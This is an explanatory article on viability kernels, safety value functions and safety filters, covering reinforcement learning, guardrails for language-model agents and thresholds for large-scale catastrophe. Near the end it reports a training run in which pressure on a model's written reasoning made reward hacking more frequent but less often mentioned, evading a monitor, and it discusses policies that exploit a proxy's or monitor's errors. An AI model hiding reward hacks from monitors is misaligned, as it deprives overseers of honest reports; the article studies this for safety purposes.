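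The proof compares the values of states inside and outside the kernel. Suppose that every unviable state leads to failure within T_f steps under any policy, and that a reward t steps ahead is discounted by γᵗ. The discounted penalty is then at least pγ^(T_f), while the rewards collected before failure are bounded, so raising p lowers the value of every unviable state without limit. Inside the kernel, a safe policy never incurs the penalty, so the value there has a lower bound that does not depend on p. For large enough p, leaving the kernel therefore always gives a lower return than staying inside it.

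One of the paper's examples is a robot on a shelf one metre long, which can drive at 0.2 m/s. Its badly designed reward is −1 per second on the shelf, 0 at the far end and +1 per second while falling, and a reward t seconds ahead counts for e^(−t). From the ledge, driving to the far end costs 1 − e^(−5), or 0.993. A fall that lasts T_f seconds earns 1 − e^(−T_f) and then costs pe^(−T_f). Driving is the better choice when p exceeds

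p* = (2 − e^(−5))e^(T_f) − 1.

For a one-second fall, p* is 4.4; for five seconds it is 295, and for ten seconds it is about 44,000. The longer a system can delay a failure that has become inevitable, the larger the penalty has to be. It helps to penalise an earlier event, such as the robot leaving the shelf.

Calculating p* requires the longest possible delay before failure, the highest reward available at unviable states and the lowest value that a safe policy achieves in the kernel. All three depend on where the kernel lies, which the designer usually does not know. Small changes to the reward can also change the penalty needed. In a model of a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, any positive penalty was enough when the satellite was rewarded only for settling at the target. When the designers rewarded every moment spent near the target's height, whatever the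 speed, the penalty had to be 111 times the reward, because a satellite could collect rewards while passing the target on its way to failure. Setting a very large penalty as a precaution can make learning numerically unstable and discourage exploration.

The theorem also assumes deterministic dynamics, a fixed upper limit on the delay before failure, and an exactly optimal policy. Many continuous models have no upper limit on this delay. For example, a pencil takes longer to fall the closer it starts to its balance point. When a neural network approximates the values, changing the value of an unviable state can also change the values of nearby viable ones, and the proof no longer applies. It is an open question whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case.

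When there is noise, designers have to tolerate some risk, and a penalty may be unable to specify how much. In another example from the paper, a policy can stay put for no reward or take a reward and fail, and the designer will tolerate failure with probability 0.1. If the penalty p is below 10, the best policy always fails, and if p is above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, every probability of failure is equally good, so no penalty singles out 0.1.

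### Adding a reward for randomness

Many learning algorithms also reward a policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the available actions. The weight on this reward is called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that the exact result fails when this reward is added. The optimal policy then gives every action some probability, including actions that leave the kernel, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe.

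They prove an approximate version for systems with finitely many states and actions. For every δ > 0, a large enough finite penalty makes the optimal policy δ-safe, meaning that in a viable state it chooses each unviable action with probability at most δ. This limit applies to each step, so with δ = 0.001 and one unviable action available at every step, the chance of leaving the kernel within 1,000 steps can still reach 63%. Engineers often deploy a version that always takes the optimal policy's most likely action, and above some finite penalty this version is completely safe.

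The entropy reward also tends to keep the policy away from the edge of the kernel, where fewer actions are viable. A safe policy's entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of the number of viable actions there, which is 1.39 for four actions and 1.10 for three. Massiani and colleagues tested this effect on a pendulum that had to stay within 90 degrees of upright. The reward drew it towards 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold. At higher temperatures the learned policy stayed closer to upright and withstood stronger random disturbances, although training had included none. A one-legged hopping robot also became more robust but hopped more slowly, and in some cases it learned to stand still.

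For any fixed penalty, a high enough temperature makes the policy unsafe again, so a designer who raises the temperature has to raise the penalty too. Massiani and colleagues observed the resistance to disturbances in experiments and leave a proof to future work.

### Learning the kernel from recorded data

A learned value function can also locate the kernel. *Safe Value Functions* shows that if every ordinary reward is zero, any positive penalty makes the value zero inside the kernel and negative outside it. But in the satellite example with a penalty of 1, some unviable states had values only about 0.005 below zero, because discounting shrinks a penalty that lies many steps ahead. A network with an error of 0.01 could classify those states as viable.

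Wang and Zhang avoid these shrinking margins by learning yes-or-no labels. Their method imitates the discrete-time elimination that finds the kernel, with one neural classifier for each round. In round k, a recorded step counts as a success if it caused no violation and ended in the set from round k − 1. A state is viable if at least one action would keep it safe, but the data include only the actions taken. Wang and Zhang therefore keep a state if its estimated chance of success under the recorded behaviour is at least 10%. They also keep any recorded state that was followed by k safe steps.

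They tested the method on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer to avoid a round obstacle. The training data were 200,000 recorded steps. The table compares the learned sets with a kernel computed on a grid. Overlap is the volume the two sets share, divided by the volume they cover together.

| Method | Overlap | Unviable states accepted | Viable states rejected | Training time |
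|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI, which uses the known dynamics | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR, which uses the same recorded data | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

The method with the greatest overlap accepted the most unviable states, and the one with the least overlap accepted none. A designer who mainly wants to avoid catastrophe might prefer FISOR, although it rejects about one in eighteen viable states.

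Wang and Zhang then used the learned sets to screen actions in 17 robot and driving tasks. If a proposed action fails the test, their controller chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost from ten candidates. Of the seven methods compared, only theirs and one other stayed within the cost limit on every task. Theirs had the lower average cost, at 4% of the limit on the robot tasks and 3% on the driving tasks. Some violations still occurred, since these costs are above zero.

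Data collection can itself cause failures. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a safety filter inside a learned model of the system, where a crash does no damage. They predict the next state with several networks and treat the model as unreliable where the networks disagree strongly. The filter has to keep the system out of both failure and these uncertain regions. As the filtered policy gathers real data, the model improves, the uncertain regions shrink and the filter can allow more actions.

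On a cart with a balancing pole, this caused at most one failure in each full training run. The method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods it was compared with, both on that task and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables, far too many for a grid. The robot's performance stopped improving early, which Eisele and colleagues take as a sign that the method explores poorly in many dimensions. The method protects the real system only where the learned model is accurate, which they check by experiment.

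### What an error near the boundary does

A verified barrier satisfies its conditions at every state of the model, whereas a learned estimate has an error rate averaged over the states tested. Wang and Zhang prove that their learned sets lie inside the corresponding sets of the exact elimination, but the proof assumes deterministic dynamics. It also assumes that the classifier's overestimates stay below a fixed limit at every state that survived the previous round, which no finite test set can establish.

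For the whole-number car, which had 18 viable states out of 28, misclassifying a single state can cause a crash on every trip. Suppose a classifier's only error is to accept the unviable state in which the car is 2 units from its limit at speed 2. A car 4 units away at speed 2 is still viable, because it can brake. But the filter lets the driver hold that speed, which takes the car to the misclassified state. From there the car reaches the limit with a speed of at least 1 and then crosses it. A driver in a hurry will take this route every time.

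Errors of this kind tend to cluster at the edge of the kernel, where viable and unviable states look most alike. A filter also does not intervene until the system nears that edge, so a policy rewarded for speed will often take it there. Accepting 0.42% of unviable states could therefore lead to a failure rate far above or below 0.42% of trips, depending on which states the policy visits.

Wrongly rejecting a viable state can also cause trouble. A car 6 units away at speed 3 can stay safe only by braking, which takes it to 3 units away at speed 2. If the classifier rejects the resulting state, the filter finds no acceptable action and must fall back on another rule, which may not brake. In Wang and Zhang's method, such an error can also spread, because a rejected state is never restored and states that depend on it may be rejected in later rounds.

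Designers can raise the score required to accept a state, which removes many of the wrongly accepted states. With the exact safety value function W, a policy can still keep the system in the set W ≥ c for any c above zero, because the best action never lets W fall. A value function that mixes safety with other rewards lacks this property. *Safe Value Functions* warns that raising the threshold on such a function can leave a set that lies inside the kernel but that no policy can keep the system in.

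## Safe sets for agents built on language models

A language model acts by producing text, which may be advice to a person or a command to a browser or a vehicle. Harmless text can still lead to harm later. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, imagine a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells the child to fetch a bowl, the child may fetch a metal one and put it in the microwave a few messages later. Specifying a microwave-safe bowl avoids this. As with a car approaching a wall, the accident has to be prevented before anything looks wrong. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore propose using safe sets, value functions and safety filters for conversations too.

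### The conversation as a state

In this formulation, the state has three parts: the state of the world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI system's internal representation z, such as a numerical encoding of the conversation so far. The system has direct access only to z, so the formulation uses two failure sets. The true failure set contains the states in which a critical human need goes unmet, for example through injury or financial ruin. The inferred failure set contains the values of z that the system classifies as possible failures. These sets can differ. For example, a driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot may have no way to detect that a remark has hurt someone.

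The person is modelled as a disturbance. A representation z is safe if a single AI policy keeps the conversation out of the inferred failure set however the person behaves, within limits that the designers choose. With a margin function ℓ in place of B, the safety value function becomes

max over AI policies of the min over human behaviour of the min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(z(t)).

If the person could do anything, hardly any cooking advice is safe, because the person might do the opposite. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers could assume, for instance, that the person won't knowingly take a harmful action.

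Their filter combines a fallback policy, which aims only at safety, with a monitor, which predicts whether the fallback would still succeed after the proposed action. If it would, the filter allows the action, and otherwise it substitutes a safe one. They state a theorem that a conversation starting in a state the monitor accepts never enters the inferred failure set, because every permitted action leads to a state from which the fallback still works. This holds for any task policy and even for a poor fallback, although the filter then intervenes often. But the theorem assumes that the monitor predicts correctly and that people stay within the chosen limits, and it does not cover failures that the system cannot recognise.

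### A safety value learned from outcomes

Pandya and colleagues built and tested a filter of this kind, called ReGuard. Their margin function measures what happens in the world rather than the wording of the agent's output. For the shopping assistant mentioned earlier, it could be the user's bank balance minus the monthly cost of living. The agent has only its representation z, which encodes the history of observations and actions, so its maximal safe set is the viability kernel in the space of representations.

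To estimate the safety value, they fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, by reinforcement learning. For each representation z and action a, the model learns

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)},

where s′ and z′ are the next world state and representation. The second term is the lowest future margin under the best later actions. The first makes repeated updates settle on one answer, with γ = 0.99. It also makes the value slightly optimistic. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure, where it is −0.1. If the failure is eleven steps away, Q is about +0.005, and the filter would still accept the action. In the driving tasks, where the car must also reach a goal, they used a different version of the formula that includes the distance to the goal.

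The filter allows an action if Q is positive. Otherwise it uses the fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest Q. Training Q therefore produces both the monitor and the fallback.

In the first test, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles. Every half-second, the guardrail receives a written description of the distances and angles and steers left, right or straight ahead. The table shows how often the car reached the goal or failed when each guardrail did all the steering.

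| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the car's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained to copy the guardrail above | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

The second and fourth guardrails used the same training method, so the difference between them comes from the quality of the judgements they were trained on. ReGuard learned directly from collisions and needed no judge. The general-purpose models received only a prompt, and newer ones might do better.

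ReGuard's monitor was weaker than these results suggest. It accepted 99% of the actions after which its fallback could keep the car safe, but it also accepted 44% of the actions after which the fallback failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the fallback's ability to recover.

The second test used a simulated online shop, where the agent could remove up to five items from a cart before checkout and had to bring the total below $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, only two more than its base model did without the training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any extra training. The margin (budget minus total) is negative whenever a cart is over budget, so a negative margin can count as failure only at checkout. The score also doesn't measure whether the user gets anything useful, so an agent that emptied a small cart would pass.

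In the third test, the guardrail could only give advice. Another language model played the driver, and one version of this driver did the opposite of the advice unless it sounded urgent. When ReGuard gave advice only at moments its monitor flagged as dangerous, the ordinary driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4% and its success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, with ReGuard intervening at 62% of time steps. For the driver that needed urgency, the failure rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1% and the success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering choice, so this experiment tested its ability to persuade the driver but not its ability to find the safe action.

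Learning from collisions and overspending requires a simulator that reliably reports these outcomes, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agent tasks lack one. Their guardrail is also trained for one fixed safety specification.

### Refusal as a fallback

Most guardrails for language models block an output that looks dangerous and offer nothing in its place. Blocking is often adequate when someone asks how to make a bomb. But if the model is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, refusing to act can cause a crash.

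Pandya and colleagues tested this by putting different guardrails around Llama models of several sizes that drove the car. One guardrail was based on Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, which they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it responded to danger by stopping the simulation, which isn't possible with a real moving car. With this guardrail, the car reached the goal no more often than with none. ReGuard had the highest success rate for every model, although they had trained it only once.

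They also gave the classifier a proper fallback, the policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered for the whole run. Success still did not improve much, because the classifier gave its warning too late. It checked whether the next state would be in C, but the fallback needed a warning before the car became unviable. A better recovery policy therefore does not help much unless the monitor leaves it enough time to act.

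### Tokens as time steps

The same ideas apply within a single reply, which a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) treats each token as a time step and offensive text as the failure set. The margin is 0.5 minus the probability that the text so far is offensive, as estimated by a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets.

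BRT-Align trains a network to predict the lowest margin the reply will reach if the model always picks its most likely next token. Because this prediction assumes the model's present policy, a negative value means that the reply will turn offensive if nobody intervenes, but it may still be recoverable. If the value is above a threshold, BRT-Align changes nothing. Otherwise, it tries random changes to the model's internal representation, up to a fixed size, and uses the one with the highest predicted value.

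For Llama2-7b, the monitor flagged 98% of the replies that turned offensive, but also 25% of those that didn't. On one set of test prompts, about 14% of this model's replies were offensive, so at these rates about six in ten alarms would be false. That would be a serious drawback if each alarm stopped the reply, but a smaller one if it led to a small correction.

Karnik and Bansal report that the monitor flags harmful replies 7 to 10 tokens in advance on average. Their table gives the position of the first flagged token, which averages between 7 and 12 for the five models. Alarms therefore come early in the reply, but the warning time also depends on when the offensive words would have appeared.

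The next table shows the effect of steering with the version trained by reinforcement learning. The first column covers only replies that were offensive without steering, while the other two cover all prompts.

| Model | Offensive replies made inoffensive | Offensive share without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama2-7b | 73.1% | 9.9% | 4.1% |
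| Ministral-8B | 69.4% | 7.5% | 3.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 54.0% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.4% | 1.9% | 1.7% |

Steering more than halved offensive output for three models but made little difference for gpt-oss-20b. If it had corrected two-thirds of that model's offensive replies and changed no others, the share would have fallen to about 0.6%. All five models show a similar gap between the expected and observed shares. Steering may have made some harmless replies offensive, though the columns are not exactly comparable because they come from different sets of runs.

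Steered replies were also less relevant to the prompt. They scored 4% to 24% lower on a standard measure of similarity between prompt and reply than those from SAP, an earlier method that keeps the representation inside a fixed region. In one example, the steered model generated a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". But BRT-Align corrected more of the offensive replies than SAP for every model and took less time, at 0.8 to 2.4 seconds per reply.

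The same classifier defined the failure set and scored the results, so the experiment shows that steering reduces what this classifier labels as offensive, which may not include everything people would find harmful. Karnik and Bansal note that they did not cover misinformation, encouragement of self-harm or deliberate attempts to defeat the filter. They say the method is compatible with any classifier, so a broader one could replace theirs.

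### Harm that builds up over many turns

A classifier can approve every message in a conversation that goes badly as a whole. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a support chatbot that is instructed to recommend professional help when a user seems at risk, but may fail to do so if the signs accumulate over several turns. The paper treats content classifiers as rough approximations of a safe set that lack forward invariance across turns. A classifier can detect that a conversation has left the set, but another mechanism is needed to keep it inside.

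They define an action as admissible if the next state is safe whatever the user or environment does. As with the car, there may be no such action in an acceptable state, for instance if a chatbot has already made promises that it can neither keep nor safely break. When their system finds no admissible reply, it generates new candidates or uses a prepared fallback.

The Grounded Observer, a system by Ramnauth and colleagues, checks each proposed reply against rules that take the earlier conversation into account. One rule might require an empathy score of at least 0.50, with a tolerance of 0.05, when the user is frustrated. A reply that scores 0.47 would pass, and one that scores 0.21 would fail. Ramnauth and colleagues used versions of the system for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. They do not claim an absolute guarantee, because the system has to estimate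 the user's state and social norms are hard to turn into measurable rules. One of their proposed extensions would predict the later consequences of a reply. Without it, the observer can accept a reply that leads to a conversation it can no longer correct.

Marín and Chaudhary's Agent Viability Framework, set out in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, monitors an agent's behaviour over hundreds of actions. It allows an action only if

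estimated capacity ≥ estimated unobserved risk + ε,

where ε is a safety margin. Capacity is roughly the probability that the action belongs to the agent's normal behaviour. The risk estimate combines changes in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups, and sequences of actions that are dangerous only in combination.

In one dangerous sequence, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 that requires a second approval. A check on individual transfers passes all five. The agent's overall behaviour drifts by only about 0.002 bits, far below the alarm threshold of 0.085. A separate rule that examines the whole sequence blocks the fifth transfer, but the first four, worth $19,200, have already gone through.

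The framework also summarises the agent's condition in a viability index, a weighted average of three margins. Because the index is an average, it can stay positive after one constraint has failed. In a second example, an agent that screens loan applications rejects a growing share of applicants from a minority group. After 500 applications, the fairness margin is −0.04, but the index is still about 0.63. The framework tracks the worst margin separately, so it would detect this failure.

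However, its forecast of the time remaining uses the average. After 300 applications, it predicts 1,219 more before the index reaches zero, although the fairness limit would fail after only 181. Overstating the time left makes a late response more likely, though Marín and Chaudhary call this error conservative. In their example, a separate limit on unequal treatment triggers the response at application 300.

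Marín and Chaudhary also prove that the framework's viability kernel is never empty. The proof assumes that the controller is always allowed to stop the agent and that a stopped agent counts as viable. Similarly, if a car could stop instantly at any speed, its kernel would be all of S. But stopping an agent does not recover money it has already sent, and may be harmful if the agent is halfway through an essential task. They describe the theorem as deliberately weak. The agent's ability to keep working within its limits depends on the controller being able to tighten its restrictions faster than the agent's behaviour drifts, which they leave as a hypothesis.

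The paper includes no quantitative evaluation. Its examples apply the formulas to assumed numbers, and it reports no measured detection rates, false alarms or comparisons with other systems.

### What the representation leaves out

The full state of a language model generating text includes the stored results of its calculations on all earlier tokens. Because this record grows with every token, Karnik and Bansal replace it with the latest token's representation at one layer of the network. That representation contains information about the earlier text, but it may not contain everything that affects the rest of the reply. Two partial replies could have nearly the same representation and continue differently, and the monitor would have to give both about the same value.

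Another problem for an agent in the world is that one conversation may be consistent with several situations. If the child has said only that the bowl is ready, the bowl could be ceramic or metal. A system that considers only the more likely case, a ceramic bowl, finds no danger. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give a stricter definition, which requires every situation consistent with z to be outside the failure set. The chatbot would then have to ask about the bowl before mentioning the microwave. For simplicity, their main formulation instead uses a single best estimate of the situation. This problem mostly doesn't arise in their driving test, because the written description includes the car's heading and its distances from the obstacles and road edges.

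Even with a complete representation, a learned value is only an estimate. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no formal guarantee, but argue that existing guardrails, which only flag and block outputs, have none either, and that their training method approximates the optimal safe controller. They suggest adding a statistical guarantee after training through conformal prediction, which uses a set of test cases to bound the error rate on new cases of the same kind. This bound may no longer hold if users change their behaviour or an attacker looks for the monitor's mistakes.

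Bajcsy and Fisac likewise expect only statistical assurances in the foreseeable future, and warn that these still allow very rare events with severe consequences. They are more optimistic about the longer term, because better AI models should also be better monitors and predict human behaviour more accurately. But the monitored agents will improve too, and like the hurried driver, they may find the few states that a monitor misjudges.

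## Choosing the functional and the threshold for large-scale catastrophe

In a 2020 podcast interview, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a space of possible states, with humans existing in only some of them. He compared the aim of staying in that region to keeping a car on the road and preventing it from overheating. Parts of the interview appear in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*.

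The simplest V is 1 if humans exist and 0 if they don't, with θ = 1. This classifies every state correctly, but B is then zero everywhere in S, so a flourishing world scores the same as one with 200 starving survivors. A useful V has to fall well before the last person dies. To build one, we need a theory of the conditions people depend on, from air and temperature to harvests and perhaps the institutions that distribute food. We can't find these conditions by Ashby's method of disturbing each variable strongly, and we have no earlier human extinction to study.

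Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, focus on extinction because it is relatively concrete and people broadly agree that it matters. Nick Bostrom's broader definition of existential risk includes anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth. A world permanently locked into a miserable political system would be in Bostrom's catastrophic set but not in Critch and Krueger's. The narrower set is easier to agree on, but it still has unclear cases, such as a future in which everyone has replaced themselves with a digital copy of their mind.

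Because small risks accumulate, a rule for humanity also needs a time horizon and a tolerated probability of failure. Critch and Krueger's estimate of natural extinction risk is a possible reference point. Humans have survived natural hazards for the past 100 centuries, so by a simple statistical rule, the chance of a natural extinction in the next century is about 1% or less. They use this figure to argue that an extinction this century would almost certainly come from human activity. A policy that tolerated a 1% chance of extinction would be generous, since that equals about 80 million expected deaths at the present population.

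### Specifying only what must not happen

A complete account of human values would rank every possible future, whereas a safe set only has to separate the acceptable ones from the rest. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as Davidad, has proposed that specifying a safe set is much easier. His deontic sufficiency hypothesis concerns features that humans can understand and that score a finite trajectory in a model of the world, with zero as the best score. The hypothesis is that, for some list of these features, humanity very probably survives if every score is near zero, and people can very probably achieve such scores with technology within reach of present science. The functional V is then the lowest of the scores, and the threshold θ is slightly below zero.

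In Dalrymple's example, someone who knows nothing about music can still protect people's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. The limit forbids some harmless sounds, which is acceptable because S only has to lie inside the set of states that are actually safe. To protect humanity, Dalrymple looks for features based on boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. Violence and pandemics cross that boundary from outside, but cancer develops within it, so the features would not require an AI system to cure cancer.

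The hypothesis would supply one component of guaranteed safe AI. This research programme combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as harm, and a verifier that proves an AI system meets the specification in the model. The proof could be a barrier certificate. It would not rule out harms that the specification left out.

The decibel limit is also an easy case, because researchers had examined many damaged ears and the limit has to protect only one organ. A list of constraints to protect humanity has to cover every way people could die, including ways nobody has thought of. An AI system that pursues a goal under twenty constraints may push a twenty-first variable to an extreme because nothing on the list discourages it. Adding constraints makes S smaller and can leave it with no viable states. For instance, a rule that no AI system may affect anyone without consent would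 forbid almost every large project, since each one changes prices or air quality for somebody.

The hypothesis is more plausible over a short period. Dalrymple is optimistic about finding conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone finds a better solution, but relying on them for decades could be risky. A few weeks of safety would be of limited use if the period ended in an unviable state, so the features would also have to protect people's ability to stay safe afterwards.

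### A margin for measurement error

Even if people agreed on V, they would have to work with a proxy V̂, such as a survey, a sensor reading or a neural network's estimate. Suppose that |V̂ − V| ≤ ε at every state. If we then require V̂ ≥ θ + ε,

V ≥ V̂ − ε ≥ θ.

With θ = 10 and ε = 3, we accept only readings of 13 or more. A reading of 12 is too low because the true value could be 9. The margin can also reject states whose true value is above the threshold. A state with V = 15 may give a reading of 12 and fail, and only states with V ≥ 16 are certain to pass.

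The rule keeps the system in S for as long as some action keeps the reading at 13 or above. To check whether such actions will remain available, we can compute a safety value function Ŵ from the proxy, using V̂ − θ in place of B. An error of at most ε at each state changes the lowest value on any trajectory by at most ε, so it also changes the best of these lowest values, which is the safety value, by at most ε. Therefore, if the model of the dynamics is correct and the best policy exists, every state with Ŵ ≥ ε is in the true kernel.

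Control barrier functions are more sensitive to error because they use the slope of V. Suppose there is one state variable x, and V̂ = V + 0.01 sin(1000x). V̂ is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope can be wrong by 10. A safety filter that uses V̂ may compute that an action raises V when the action lowers it.

### When a policy searches for the proxy's mistakes

Nobody can bound the proxy's error at every state for something as complicated as the condition of a civilisation. People can, however, test the proxy on a sample and report how often it is wrong, or by how much on average. A low average error gives little protection against a policy that optimises V̂, because optimisation steers the policy towards states where the proxy is wrong, just as the hurried driver kept reaching the one misclassified state.

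Suppose a proxy scores 10,000 plans. Its scores are exact for 9,999 of them, but it overrates one disastrous plan by 50 points, which puts that plan at the top. The average error is only 0.005 points. A policy that picks a plan at random has a 0.01% chance of disaster, but a policy that picks the highest-scoring plan chooses the disastrous one every time.

Ordinary random error has a similar effect. Suppose every available plan has V = 9, just below θ = 10, and the proxy adds a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. We again accept only scores of at least 13. Each plan has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of passing, but a policy that searches through 100,000 plans has a 96% chance of finding at least one that passes. Any plan that passes is unacceptable, because its true value is still below θ.

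Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a test of this kind can rule out little. In their model, humans give state x the value f(x), and an AI agent gives it the value g(x). Researchers check that g resembles f, then let the agent optimise the world for g with power k. In one version, the probability of state x is proportional to p(x)e^(kg(x)), where p(x) is its initial probability. The paper calls g catastrophic if the expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as k grows without limit, for every initial distribution and every method of optimisation.

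The first example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. The trains crash if both turn and are safe otherwise. The agent's values are correct except for the crash. The last two columns of the table give the formula's results when all four states are equally likely at the start.

| State | Human value | Agent's value | Probability at k = 10 | Probability at k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
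| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 26% | 0.7% |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4% | about 0% |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2% | about 0% |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1.0 | 70% | 99.3% |

In the finite version of the model, values run from 0 to 1, and the researchers' test limits the share of states on which f and g differ. If humans don't value every state equally and consider no state perfect (f < 1 everywhere), a catastrophic g can pass whenever the test allows g to differ from f on even one state. A junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings, so the researchers would have to get all 1,024 values right to rule out a catastrophic g. The requirement is looser if humans consider some states perfect. No value can exceed 1, so a catastrophic g must also undervalue every perfect state, which makes it differ from f on more states.

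In the continuous version, the state consists of n numbers between 0 and 1, and f and g are continuous functions that each reach both 0 and 1. g passes the test if, at a state drawn from some probability density, it differs from f by more than α with probability less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every f and every positive α and β, some catastrophic g passes. They construct g by adding a spike to f at the worst state. The spike reaches 1 but is so thin that the test almost never samples it.

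This is compatible with the margin rule, which limits the largest error, whereas the test limits only how often large errors occur. If |g − f| ≤ α at every state, the state that g ranks highest has a human value within 2α of the best possible. Limiting how steep f and g can be would also exclude very thin spikes. Suppose neither function changes by more than 5 times the largest change in any coordinate, and α = 0.1. If g is 1 where f is 0, the two must differ by more than 0.1 throughout a region at least 0.09 wide in each coordinate. With one coordinate, that region covers at least 9% of the states, so random testing soon finds it. With ten coordinates, it may cover only 0.09¹⁰ of them, or about one state in 30 billion.

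Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one, and they describe the spike as unnatural. Their theorems also concern what happens as optimisation increases without limit. One remedy they mention is a quantiliser, an agent that chooses at random from the top fraction q of its options. With the 10,000 plans above and q = 1%, the agent picks the disastrous plan with probability 1%. This is 100 times the risk of choosing at random from all the plans, but far less than the 100% risk of always choosing the top plan.

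Google observed a proxy diverge from its target during training. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety and security report on that model, analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model, and Cheng (2026) quotes the findings in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The training put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which is also where a monitor would look for reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

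If those signs track the number of hacks, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions. The comparison does not establish that the pressure also caused the extra hacking.

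### Who sets θ and what may be traded

People can disagree about θ even if they agree on V, and the effective threshold then depends on both their judgements and the rule for combining them. Suppose three governments want thresholds of 8, 10 and 13. If all three must approve a state, the effective threshold is 13. If two approvals are enough it is 10, and if one is enough it is 8. Anyone who thinks the world is already below θ faces a further problem, because a filter that only preserves safety does not help when the current state is already unsafe.

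Critch raises a related difficulty about AI systems that serve many people. If some of those people are quickly getting rich while others are getting poor, the systems are aligned with only some of them, and he expects a long debate about whether that counts as success. He considers this important, but notes that we can ask whether AI led to human extinction without settling that debate. Extinction avoids the dispute because it affects everyone, but a higher θ, set at famine or the loss of political freedom, brings it back.

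Even a complete list of what people care about does not specify how much of one thing they would give up for another. In another version of their model, Cross and colleagues assume that the agent cares about exactly the same attributes as humans and always prefers more of each, but can weigh them differently. The agent always ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the attainable outcomes are bounded, the agent's weighting can lead it to any point on that frontier, including the one humans like least. In their restaurant example, an agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

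A separate threshold for each attribute limits the damage when an agent weights the attributes wrongly. Suppose human value is 2a + b, the agent maximises a + 2b, and a and b are non-negative and sum to at most 10. The agent chooses a = 0 and b = 10, which gives a human value of 10 out of a possible 20. If both attributes must be at least 4, it chooses a = 4 and b = 6, which gives a human value of 14. This is the advantage of using the minimum across needs instead of an average, and it does not require anyone to know the correct weights.

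The same approach fails when applied across people. If V is the condition of the worst-off person, every state is catastrophic, because someone is always dying. V therefore has to allow some trade-off between people, for example by measuring the share of humanity whose basic needs are all met. With θ at 99%, about 80 million people could lack food or water in a state that counts as safe. Control theory offers no way to decide whether that is acceptable.

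### Slow decline

Critch points out that many ways of destroying the world would take years, unlike a car accident. If people compare each year only with the last, they may never object. Suppose V starts at 100 and falls by 1% a year. A rule forbidding annual losses above 2% would never be broken, but V would halve in 69 years.

With a fixed threshold, the barrier inequality can detect this decline early. Let θ = 50, so B = V − 50, and require dB/dt ≥ −0.02B. At V = 100, B may fall by at most 1 a year, which is its actual rate of decline. At V = 90, the permitted fall is 0.8 a year and the actual fall is 0.9. The decline violates the inequality as soon as V drops below 100, about 69 years before V reaches θ. The inequality can detect the decline only if V includes whatever is declining.

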